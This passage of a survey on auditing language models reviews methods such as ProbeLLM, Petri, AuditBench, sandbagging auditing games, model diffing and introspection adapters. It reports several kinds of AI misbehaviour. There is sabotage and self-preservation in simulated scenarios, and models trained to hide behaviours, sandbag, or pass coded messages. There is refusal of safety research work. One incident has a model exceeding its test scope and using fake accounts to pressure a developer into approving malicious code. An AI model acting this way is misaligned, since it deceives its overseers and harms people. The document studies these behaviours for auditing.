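A search doesn't need a detailed rubric if every question has a checkable answer. *ProbeLLM* starts from benchmark questions that the target got wrong. A language model then writes new questions, either on subjects unlike those already tried or as variations on an earlier question. It can search the web and run code to find the correct answers, so the judge only has to compare the target's answer with the correct one.

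The questions form a tree, with each new question branching off an earlier one. To decide which branch to extend, ProbeLLM computes

score(*v*) = *E*(*v*) / *N*(*v*) + β × √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*))

where *N*(*v*) is the number of times the search has extended the branch at question *v*, *E*(*v*) is how many of those attempts produced a wrong answer, and *u* is the question that *v* came from. The first part favours branches with many errors and the second favours branches that the search has barely tried. Suppose that β is 0.5 and *N*(*u*) is 12. A branch with 8 errors in 10 attempts scores 1.05, while one with 1 error in 2 attempts scores 1.06, so ProbeLLM extends the less explored branch next.

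The researchers tested 12 models on five benchmarks, with 100 tests per benchmark, and error rates ranged from 31% to 90%. They then clustered each model's failures and found that models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.864. They take this as a sign that weaker models fail in more diverse ways.

But every model had the same number of tests, so a model with a higher error rate had more failures to cluster. The published error rates imply these failure totals for four of the models.

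| Model | Failures in 500 tests | Clusters | Failures per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 209 | 10 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293 | 11 | 27 |
| Ministral 14B | 325 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 19 | 21 |

Llama had nearly twice as many failures as DeepSeek and nearly twice as many clusters. The correlation could therefore arise even if the two models' failures were equally diverse. A fairer comparison would cluster the same number of failures from each model, say 200.

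The number of failures doesn't fully explain the number of clusters. In another experiment with four benchmarks, GPT-4o mini had about 250 failures in 10 clusters, while a newer 8B Ministral model had about 228 in 16. Ministral's failures may really be more diverse, but the number of clusters also varies between searches of the same model. GPT-5.2 had 5 clusters at an error rate of 29% in that experiment, but 10 at 32% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the questions. The clusters also partly reflect the search method, because ProbeLLM writes variations on questions that the target got wrong, so one unusual mistake can grow into a cluster.

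Many failures didn't fit any cluster. The share was between 32% and 51% for the five models with published figures. Some may be isolated mistakes, and others may belong to weaknesses the search didn't explore enough.

Using checkable answers moves the risk of error from the judge to the answer key. People who reviewed a sample always agreed with the judge's comparison, but they accepted only about 94% of the reference answers as correct. If 6 of 100 questions have a wrong reference answer and the target model fails 36, up to one in six of those failures could be false.

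ProbeLLM can find failures that no one has described in advance. For instance, it found a cluster of GPT-5.2's errors about hyperfine splitting, a detail of a technique for studying molecules, which few auditors would have thought to test. But it can only discover new kinds of wrong answers, so it would miss a model that flatters its users or answers in the wrong language if its facts were right.

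A language model describes each cluster based on typical failures, borderline failures and the most similar questions that the target answered correctly. Including these successes makes an overly broad description less likely, but the procedure doesn't test the description on new questions. Each question cost less than 10 cents on average, so testing a description on 30 new ones would cost about $3.

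OpenAI looks for unnamed failures by having AI judges review conversations with real users, paying attention to those in which the user's mood gets worse. These conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's published rules for its models. The judges also found problems that users didn't seem to notice. But a worsening mood is only a rough guide. If 1% of all conversations contained a violation, about 98% of those with a worsening mood would contain none. Tracking mood would also be a poor way to find flattery, which users may enjoy.

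### Simulated audits with Petri

Some failures appear only when a model works on a longer task with tools. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, simulates such situations. A researcher writes a short instruction describing what to test. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tools. It can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge scores the whole transcript for behaviour such as deception.

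Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. With version 3.0 in May, Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people would see the results as neutral. Petri now includes over 170 scenarios, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. A companion program, Bloom, writes its own scenarios for a behaviour the user names.

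Anthropic describes Petri as a way to surface new misaligned behaviours, but according to a grant proposal on the funding platform Manifund, tools like Petri don't find new categories of problems because people supply the scenarios. Both can be true, since a target may do something unexpected in a scenario about self-preservation, but someone had to think of testing self-preservation first. The judge may also overlook behaviour that its rubric doesn't cover.

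The target may also realise that it is taking part in a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, compared Petri's transcripts with records of real use. Petri's passed as the real ones in only 4.6% of comparisons, when about 50% would be expected if the two were indistinguishable. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8% but didn't significantly change how often the target cheated on its tasks, so the lack of realism may not have distorted that result much.

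Repeated runs are also hard to compare. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* explains that, by default, the auditor invents a new environment for each run. If a target misbehaves in one run but not the next, the cause could be a detail that appeared in only one of them.

### What counts as misbehaviour in Gram

In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind adapted Petri to test whether AI agents sabotage the work they are given. They ran Gemini models through 17 simulated coding and research scenarios that gave the models a reason for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs.

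The auditor model's instructions made a large difference, which is a form of analyst bias. According to a post about the project, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Petri's auditor normally tries to provoke misbehaviour and sometimes starts the target's answer with misaligned reasoning. Gram's auditor had instructions only to simulate the situation and watch. When the researchers told it to provoke the target instead, the rate rose to as much as 8%.

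The team attributes many of the cases to "overeagerness", which takes two forms. Sometimes Gemini identified a scenario as fictional and played the part of a misaligned AI. At other times it pursued its goal so hard that it ignored limits the user had implied but not stated.

To find the causes, an investigator agent rebuilt a scenario with fixed surroundings and changed one thing at a time. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace Gemini. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Lindner and colleagues found that making the surroundings more realistic and giving fewer hints generally brought the rates close to zero.

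This experiment also helps to rule out judge errors. A judge with a specificity of 97% would report misbehaviour in about 3% of runs even if there were none, so an overall rate of 2–3% isn't convincing on its own. But the reports almost disappeared when the researchers deleted one sentence, whereas scattered errors would have continued.

The 2–3% rate can be interpreted in different ways. If a model sabotages a task because it thinks it is acting in a story, the rate may be weak evidence of what it would do in real work. One reader of the post objected that the model's actions matter more than whether it was playing a role. Someone replying on behalf of the team argued that being too sensitive to certain phrases is itself a form of misalignment, because people can't avoid every phrase that might trigger the behavior. They also doubted that being willing to play a misaligned character differs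 much from being close to misaligned.

The two forms of overeagerness probably need to be handled differently. Playing along with a story should matter less when the work is clearly real, although a model may not always be able to tell that it is. Ignoring a user's unstated limits could do damage in real work too, and the team describes overeagerness as a risk when agents work on their own. A single rate combines both forms and also depends on the choice of scenarios, which is one reason the team prefers to analyse specific cases.

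A second set of tests offers some evidence about how models behave in real work. The team gave Gemini models tasks in Google's own safety research code, where a misaligned model could have weakened the software that monitors it. Without added prompts, none of the models schemed. When the researchers added prompts that encouraged more independence but gave no hidden goal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only with two of the ten prompts.

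The UK's AI Security Institute also had to decide what counts as sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with some of the work. Refusing openly isn't sabotage, because the user can see it and turn to someone else, but it could count as a failure under SURF's rubric for refusing harmless requests.

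## Audits of language models with planted hidden behaviours

Researchers measure how much an audit misses by planting behaviours in language models, as others did with classifiers, and asking people or investigator agents to find them. They usually train the model to deny the behaviour, so an auditor can't find it just by asking.

### Human teams and a hidden objective

Several later studies build on an auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The game concerns reward models, programs that imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. A chatbot that learns a reward model's errors can exploit them to get high scores. The researchers invented 52 such errors, including one that gives high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, that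 reward models make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it hadn't practised exploiting, so it had acquired a general tendency to seek high scores. The researchers also trained it never to admit this tendency.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what their colleagues had done to it. Three of them could also examine a sample of its training data. After exploring freely, each team was told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others with the same cause. A correct answer had to trace the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify all 52.

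The three teams with access to the training data succeeded and the fourth team failed. The decisive step was finding the few documents that described the errors. A team could then read the list of errors in those documents, or ask the model what it knew about reward models. On the best team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. But *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that tens of researcher-hours weren't enough for every team.

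That researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. The researcher entered phrases like "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. Anthropic later found that searching the training documents for text with a similar meaning worked just as well. The game may therefore have been easier than a real audit, where a small set of documents may not explain what is wrong.

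The experiment was also small. Three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true success rate, and one team without training data is too few to show how much the data mattered.

### An investigator agent in the same game

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave an investigator agent the same task. The agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and inspect its internal features. It succeeded in 13% of single runs. Because it tended to fixate on early hypotheses, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

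This kind of fixation is analyst bias in a model. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent tests whether the target recommends bottled water too often and confirms that it does. The finding is correct, but an agent that spends the rest of its run collecting more cases of it won't find what bottled water and chocolate have in common. One of Zgraggen's students similarly fixated on a first finding about sleep. An agent's earlier notes also remain in the text it works from, which probably makes a first guess harder to drop.

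Pooling runs helps because they can start from different guesses. One run may turn up the water and another the chocolate, and whoever compares the reports can look for a common cause. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds would be 1 − 0.87^*n*, or 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. Pooling can do worse than this because runs of the same model may start from the same guess, and someone still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

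The human teams seem to have done better than a single agent. If their true success rate had been the single agent's 13%, the chance of at least three of the four teams succeeding would have been less than 1%. At the pooled agents' rate of 42%, the chance would have been about 20%, so the experiment can't show whether the teams were better than the pooled agents. The pooled result is probably the fairer comparison, since a team also combines several people's ideas.

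Even this comparison is rough. The human teams had to list all 52 errors, while Anthropic describes the agent's task as uncovering the hidden goal. The time limits and tools also differed, and one human team had no access to the training data. Anthropic also used the game to develop the agent, which may have inflated its score. On the other hand, the agent sometimes lost track of its own work in long investigations, which people rarely do. The 13% and 42% figures are therefore more useful for comparing versions of the agent than for ranking agents against people.

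Anthropic built another agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for any worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it did so by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review to separate real problems from false alarms.

### AuditBench

Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, and a test with one planted objective is weak evidence about others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for agents to audit repeatedly. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular situations.

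The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. One method used only answers that hid the behaviour, while the other, KTO, also penalised answers that revealed it. This produced four models for each behaviour. In a blog post from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues report that KTO reduced confessions from about 51% to 2% of test prompts for the models trained on documents, and from 9% to 1% for those trained on conversations.

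The investigator agent used Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model decided whether any guess was right. The researchers tested 13 tool configurations, running each one 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 runs. The table shows the success rates for some of the configurations.

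| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the March post, the figure for conversation is about 37%. Text completion means giving the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. The agent can also make the model write the user's next message, or force its answer to begin with certain words. These techniques helped only when another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results at once. Steering adds a pattern to the model's internal activity, in this case one associated with honest answers.

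The gains came mostly from the models trained on documents. With generated prompts, text completion succeeded in 87% of runs on the document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training and 83% of runs on those with KTO. Its overall average was 58%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. Text completion presumably works better on document-trained models because they can reproduce parts of the documents about their own behaviour when they continue raw text. On conversation-trained models with KTO, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

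Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future model with a hidden behaviour that was not deliberately planted. As with the classifier benchmarks, the way researchers plant a failure affects which method looks best. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may also make a behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually over a model's whole training.

### Which behaviours the agent missed

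The agent needed only conversation to find behaviours that show up in ordinary answers. It reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user, and it identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. The agent did much worse when the behaviour depended on a situation it had no reason to create. Two such behaviours were giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and inserting coded messages about AI welfare into text only when the model believes it is producing training data.

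Generated prompts can reveal such a situation. When the agent had the first of these models write messages as a user, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and noticed the favouritism. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, although it had rarely done so in conversation.

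The average success rate of 35.5% therefore combines behaviours the agent nearly always finds with others it almost never finds. This limits how much pooling runs can help. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, conversation succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. Ten independent runs at that rate would include at least one success 48% of the time. On a version with stronger secrecy training, the success rate in the March post was 0%, so more runs of the same kind would probably have been useless, and an auditor would need a different tool or starting point.

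### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They had a language model judge separately whether the tools' output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often didn't make audits more successful.

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without generated prompts, the agent never used it. When the agent could choose the opening words of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. Much of the benefit of generating prompts automatically comes from the second language model trying many options that the agent wouldn't have tried.

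A tool can also draw the agent's attention to the wrong thing. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage and similar high-stakes situations, while most of the planted behaviours don't. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents using conversation alone almost never raised. Success on the animal welfare models fell from 60 to 37 of 64 runs. The summaries were more relevant to models that agree with users even when the users are wrong, and success on those models rose from 17 to 41 runs.

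Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these confessions. On the document-trained models with weaker secrecy training, the agent did 11 points worse with this steering than with conversation alone.

In other cases the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent still reported it as flattery. The evidence is easier to interpret for an auditor who already knows the answer, because the agent has to think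 of the right hypothesis among many.

The investigator was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. The result is still a good reason to test a new auditing tool with the agent or person who will use it. Johnson and colleagues gave similar advice about slice discovery algorithms.

### Wrong guesses and models with nothing to find

AuditBench measures recall, so an agent that named the planted behaviour along with nine invented ones would score 100%, even though 90% of its guesses were wrong. An auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviours could pick ten at random, without examining the model, and succeed 71% of the time. The agent didn't have this list, so its success rates reflect real investigation, but they don't show how much a developer could trust any one of its guesses.

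Some of the other nine guesses may describe real behaviour that nobody planted, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the habits Llama already had, so these guesses shouldn't all be counted as false. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so there is no unmodified model on which to count false alarms. A better test would include unmodified models, let the agent report that it found nothing, and check every guess on new prompts.

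A few studies have included models with nothing to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a trigger, and three were benign. The researchers also gave some of the models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, and two after they were allowed to train the models further. These scores shouldn't be compared with a coin toss, because the auditors had to work out which tests each model was sandbagging on.

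Planted distractions made the auditors' task harder. In an earlier trial game, the auditors had 40 person-hours and the benign models had no planted distractions. They put the chance of sandbagging at 15%, 15% and 30% for the three benign models, so they raised no false alarm. Taylor and colleagues note that the lack of distractions made this fairly easy. In the main game, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, the distracting habits caused false positives in classifiers that read the models' internal activity, which made the auditors less confident in a method that had looked promising.

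The benign models also had natural oddities. The one that received 30% kept forgetting to close curly brackets in a hacking test, which lowered its score much as sandbagging would. The auditors correctly attributed this to a harmless quirk. They also found seemingly deliberate errors in a sandbagging model, but called the evidence inconclusive because the errors didn't recur consistently when they reran the test. Such caution prevents false discoveries but can also lead auditors to miss a real one.

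Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report an audit with much better results in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign versions as controls. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

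Petri's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the program left these notes out when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. The average scores didn't help either, because the benign versions also misbehaved in various ways. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

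Treutlein and colleagues made the task easier by not training the saboteurs to hide their behaviour. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Two benign models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still flag neither in a quarter of such tests.

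### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Some newer methods avoid the search for a revealing prompt. If the auditor also has the model from before its latest training, a program can compare the two. Kocher and colleagues run both models on ordinary web text and look at the score that each gives every possible next token. For a token *v* after a text *x*, the change is

Δ(*v*, *x*) = score in the trained model − score in the original model

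At each point in the text, the program lists the tokens whose scores rose most, then finds which tokens appear most often across these lists. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in a text about something else. The method can detect this change even when it is far too small to affect what the model writes, so it can reveal behaviour that doesn't appear in ordinary answers.

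In models with planted biases, the program found words related to more than a third of the biases in a single pass, without anyone telling it what to look for. Someone still has to turn these words into a failure hypothesis and test it. The words can also point to harmless traces of the training. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code, for example, one group of tokens was almost entirely capital letters because the training documents had headings in capitals.

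Comparing the models' written answers has a similar weakness. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two methods correctly reported that a modified model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself. These changes were a side effect of the training, not the planted behaviour. Such a report could take up an auditor's time much as a false discovery would, though it isn't one in the statistical sense.

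*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies two comparison methods to AuditBench. The first keeps only the strongest direction of change in the model's weights, which should isolate the planted behaviour. It greatly improved results on models trained on documents but hardly helped with those trained on conversations. As the audited model writes, the second method exaggerates the differences between its token scores and the original model's. This performed about as well, and a model with a safety prompt can serve as the reference if the original is unavailable.

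### Training a model to report its own behaviour

Another approach is to make the model describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small add-on, called an adapter, that made each model describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new model derived from the same original and ask that model whether it does anything unusual.

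With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison. The current AuditBench paper gives 58% for its best tool, so the adapter's real lead may be small. On a replica of the model from the auditing game, answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. But none of the answers mentioned the model's aim of getting high scores from reward models, so this result wouldn't have won the game.

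The adapter also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models without the behaviours it had learned to describe, the models still tended to report those behaviours, especially the original, unmodified model. For the two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' game, 33.0% of answers mentioned something like sandbagging, as did 15.8% of answers from comparable models that weren't sandbagging. A single such answer is therefore weak evidence, but the difference in rates could help an auditor decide which models to examine more closely.

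*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) counts wrong answers directly, which AuditBench does not. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the introspection adapter on seven models with planted behaviours and one without. They also tested their own method, SAR, which trains a separate adapter for each model from that model's training data. They asked each model 100 general questions five times and sorted the answers.

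| | Introspection adapter | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct report | 39% | 66% |
| Answers that claim a wrong behaviour | 59% | 29% |

The first row has the same weakness as AuditBench's score, because one correct answer in five counts as a success. The second row shows what an auditor would have to sort through. For two of the planted behaviours, at least 99% of the introspection adapter's answers confidently described something other than the planted behaviour, so an auditor couldn't have told from their tone that the method had failed. On the model with nothing planted, the adapter's wrong answers were mostly invented quirks.

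SAR's advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table. After using human raters to check the language model that sorted the answers, Kutsyk and Zieliński estimated that the introspection adapter produced wrong claims 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as SAR, rather than twice as often. Shenoy and colleagues' adapters also worked better on larger models, and their main results come from a model five times the size of the 14-billion-parameter models that Kutsyk and Zieliński used. SAR requires the data used to train the model, which an outside auditor often won't have. With SAR, more than a quarter of the answers still described a behaviour the model didn't have.

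### Testing how quickly a model learns a behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from a suspicion. They train the model on a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour but allow only a small share of the trainable parameters to change, typically 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should need less change to show it everywhere. To measure this, they calculate

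recovered share = behaviour score with a fraction *p* of parameters / behaviour score with all parameters

and compare the result with that of other models or other behaviours. If *p* is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears.

The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from an unmodified Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were related to the hidden behaviours but didn't match them exactly. However, Kane and colleagues had chosen models that already showed their behaviour fairly clearly compared with the original. They also tested five models of their own, each of which showed its hidden behaviour only when told in the prompt that nobody would review the answers. Limited training distinguished these models from clean ones, which ten standard prompting attacks had failed to do.

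One test concerned a natural failure rather than a planted one. The WeirdChat search had found prompts that made a Qwen3.6 model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. It is encouraging that two such different methods agree, although finding no prompts doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent.

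Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there. The method can only test for behaviours the auditor already suspects, and the auditor must first collect examples of them. A positive result also doesn't show which prompts trigger the behaviour, so the auditor would still have to search for them.

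## What carries over from classifiers to language models

Slice discovery algorithms need a fixed dataset with a correct label and one prediction for each example, and most rely on the model treating similar inputs alike. Some tests of language models meet most of these conditions. For instance, Repantis and colleagues audited Claude Haiku 4.5 on fixed sets of questions with known answers, much as one would audit a classifier. Audits of open-ended behaviour usually meet none of these conditions.

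Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes promises refunds that the shop's rules don't allow. It does this in 15% of answers to customers who mention a bereavement and 5% of answers to everyone else.

### Prompts instead of a dataset

Anyone can count how many examples in a dataset belong to a slice, but in an audit that number depends on which prompts the auditor writes. Suppose a chatbot fails on 15% of prompts that mention a bereavement and 5% of other prompts. Its overall failure rate will be about 10% if 250 of an auditor's 500 prompts mention a bereavement, but about 5.2% if only 10 do. Neither figure is the failure rate among real customers.

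The performance gap against all prompts also depends on this choice, but the gap against the other prompts is 10 points for both auditors, so comparing a slice with the rest works better here than comparing it with the average. But the prompts about bereavement may also be longer or more emotional than the others. The auditor can deal with this by sending each prompt twice, with and without the bereavement.

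Such pairs are much harder to produce with photographs. Johnson and colleagues had to drop 44 of their 180 hypotheses because they found too few matching photos, whereas an auditor of a language model can write the missing prompts. The auditor then has to write enough varied examples rather than collect every matching text, which is SemSlicer's task.

Nobody can search all possible prompts. SliceLine's guarantee of finding the highest-scoring slices holds only for the table it searches. Prompts written for an audit may also differ from what customers type, so a confirmed failure could be rare in practice.

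### Judgements instead of labels

A wrong label from a classifier is always an error, but a chatbot behaviour such as refusing to answer can be right for one prompt and wrong for another. If a chatbot refuses 30% of chemistry questions and 5% of other questions, it may be too cautious about chemistry, or the chemistry questions may include more requests for poisons. An algorithm that counted every refusal as an error would report "chemistry" in both cases, so someone has to decide which refusals were justified.

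A judge model can make that decision, but its error rates may differ between the groups. Suppose the chatbot fails on 5% of prompts, whether or not they mention a bereavement, and the judge catches 95% of the failures. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of the good answers to ordinary prompts but 10% of the good answers to prompts that mention a bereavement, the measured failure rates will be 7.6% and 14.3%. Auditors should therefore check the judge's accuracy separately in each group they compare.

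The thresholds of 10 or 20 percentage points used for image classifiers also make little sense for rare but dangerous behaviour. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in 0.1% of its answers to most users and 2% of its answers to teenagers, the gap is less than 2 points, but the risk is 20 times as high for teenagers. Reporting both rates makes both differences visible.

### Many answers to one prompt

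An image classifier normally gives the same prediction each time it processes the same photo. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may fail on a prompt once and succeed the next time.

The UK's AI Security Institute saw this when it asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had internet access, and according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving malicious code. At a rate of 9 in 43, a single run would miss such behaviour about four times in five. Even with 43 runs, the 95% confidence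 interval for the rate is about 10% to 36%.

Random variation in a model's answers can also produce spurious clusters. If a chatbot has a 20% chance of failing on each of 100 very similar prompts, collecting one answer per prompt will give about 20 failures. An algorithm that weights errors heavily may group those failures together, although nothing about their prompts sets them apart. Collecting several answers per prompt and clustering on the failure rates would make this less likely.

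### Similar prompts and similar behaviour

Prompts that look almost the same can lead to opposite behaviour, as when a pair of brackets stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from rejecting a correct sum. A model can also fail for the same reason on prompts that look different. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, when asked whether London or Montreal is further north, chose Montreal, and that it also said someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, perhaps because the model associates cold places with the north. An algorithm that clustered prompts by subject might group these two prompts with many geography questions that GPT-5 answers correctly.

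Zhang, Wald and colleagues propose asking a person which examples belong together. Their program trains a small classifier on a few examples labelled as inside or outside a slice. It then selects more examples for the person to label, typically those with the least certain predictions, and retrains the classifier with the new labels.

They tested this on online comments from a toxicity dataset, using Llama 3.1 8B's internal representations as the classifier's input. One slice consisted of comments that readers had disagreed with. With 250 labels out of a possible 12,504, the best classifier correctly predicted whether a comment belonged to this slice 85.8% of the time. Labeling the comments the classifier was least certain about also worked better than labeling comments chosen at random.

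The 85.8% accuracy is hard to interpret because Zhang, Wald and colleagues don't report how common the slice is. If readers had disagreed with 15% of the comments, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. The figure is also the highest the method reached on the test data, so it is probably somewhat too high. The other three setups reached 81% to 83% with 1,000 to 3,500 labels.

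Some slices were much easier to learn than others. In a comparison using a simpler classifier, a few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians with high accuracy. For comments that readers disagreed with or found sad, accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments about a group of people tend to share words, while a reader's reaction depends on more than the wording. A slice such as "the user wants reassurance" may be more like the slices based on readers' reactions.

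The experiment shows that a model's representations can help mark out a slice someone has already defined. It doesn't show that the method can discover a new slice, or that Llama made more errors on these slices.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups tasks by what the model does instead of what the prompt looks like. The program is for regression testing, which checks whether a change to a system has made anything worse. The researchers applied it to an AI agent that fixes software problems, using a benchmark of 500 tasks. They used the agent's logs to calculate ten measures, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how much the edits concentrated on one file. The program then searched for groups of 5 to 19 tasks with similar measures and mostly the same result, either success or failure.

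The groups can reveal losses that an average hides. After one change to the agent's instructions, the share of solved tasks rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of 60 groups got worse. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because a group counted as worse after a single extra failure.

On average, 97% to 98% of the tasks in a group had the same result, compared with 74% to 84% for ordinary clustering. This is a weak test because the program used those results to form the groups, and Muse and colleagues didn't check whether new tasks would fit the same pattern.

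After a change, the program reruns a few tasks from each group and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. With one task per group, the ranking scored 8% to 34% higher than a random order on a measure of how early the worsened groups appeared. With four tasks per group, it scored 37% to 46% higher, but this required rerunning 208 to 240 of the 500 tasks. A random order is also a weak baseline, because a group in which the agent had failed every task can't get worse. Putting the previously successful groups first would probably improve on it.

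A developer can use these groups to retest known tasks, but not to predict where the agent will fail on new ones, because a new task's group depends on how the agent behaves while working on it. In an audit, the groups could only suggest possible failures to test for.

### How many responses an audit needs

The shop's auditor may not know about the refund promises yet. If they occur in 1% of answers, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent answers is 1 − 0.99^*n*. This reaches 95% at *n* = 299, so the auditor needs about 300 answers, and someone has to check the ones the judge flags.

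How the auditor collects the 300 answers also matters. A 1% rate could mean that every prompt triggers the behaviour in 1% of its answers, or that 1% of prompts trigger it every time. With ten answers to each of 30 prompts, the chance of seeing the behaviour is 95% in the first case but 26% in the second. With one answer to each of 300 prompts, it is 95% in both, so an auditor looking for unknown failures should use many prompts and collect few answers to each.

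Once the auditor has a hypothesis, the next step is to compare two groups of prompts. The approximate number of independent responses needed in each group is

*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

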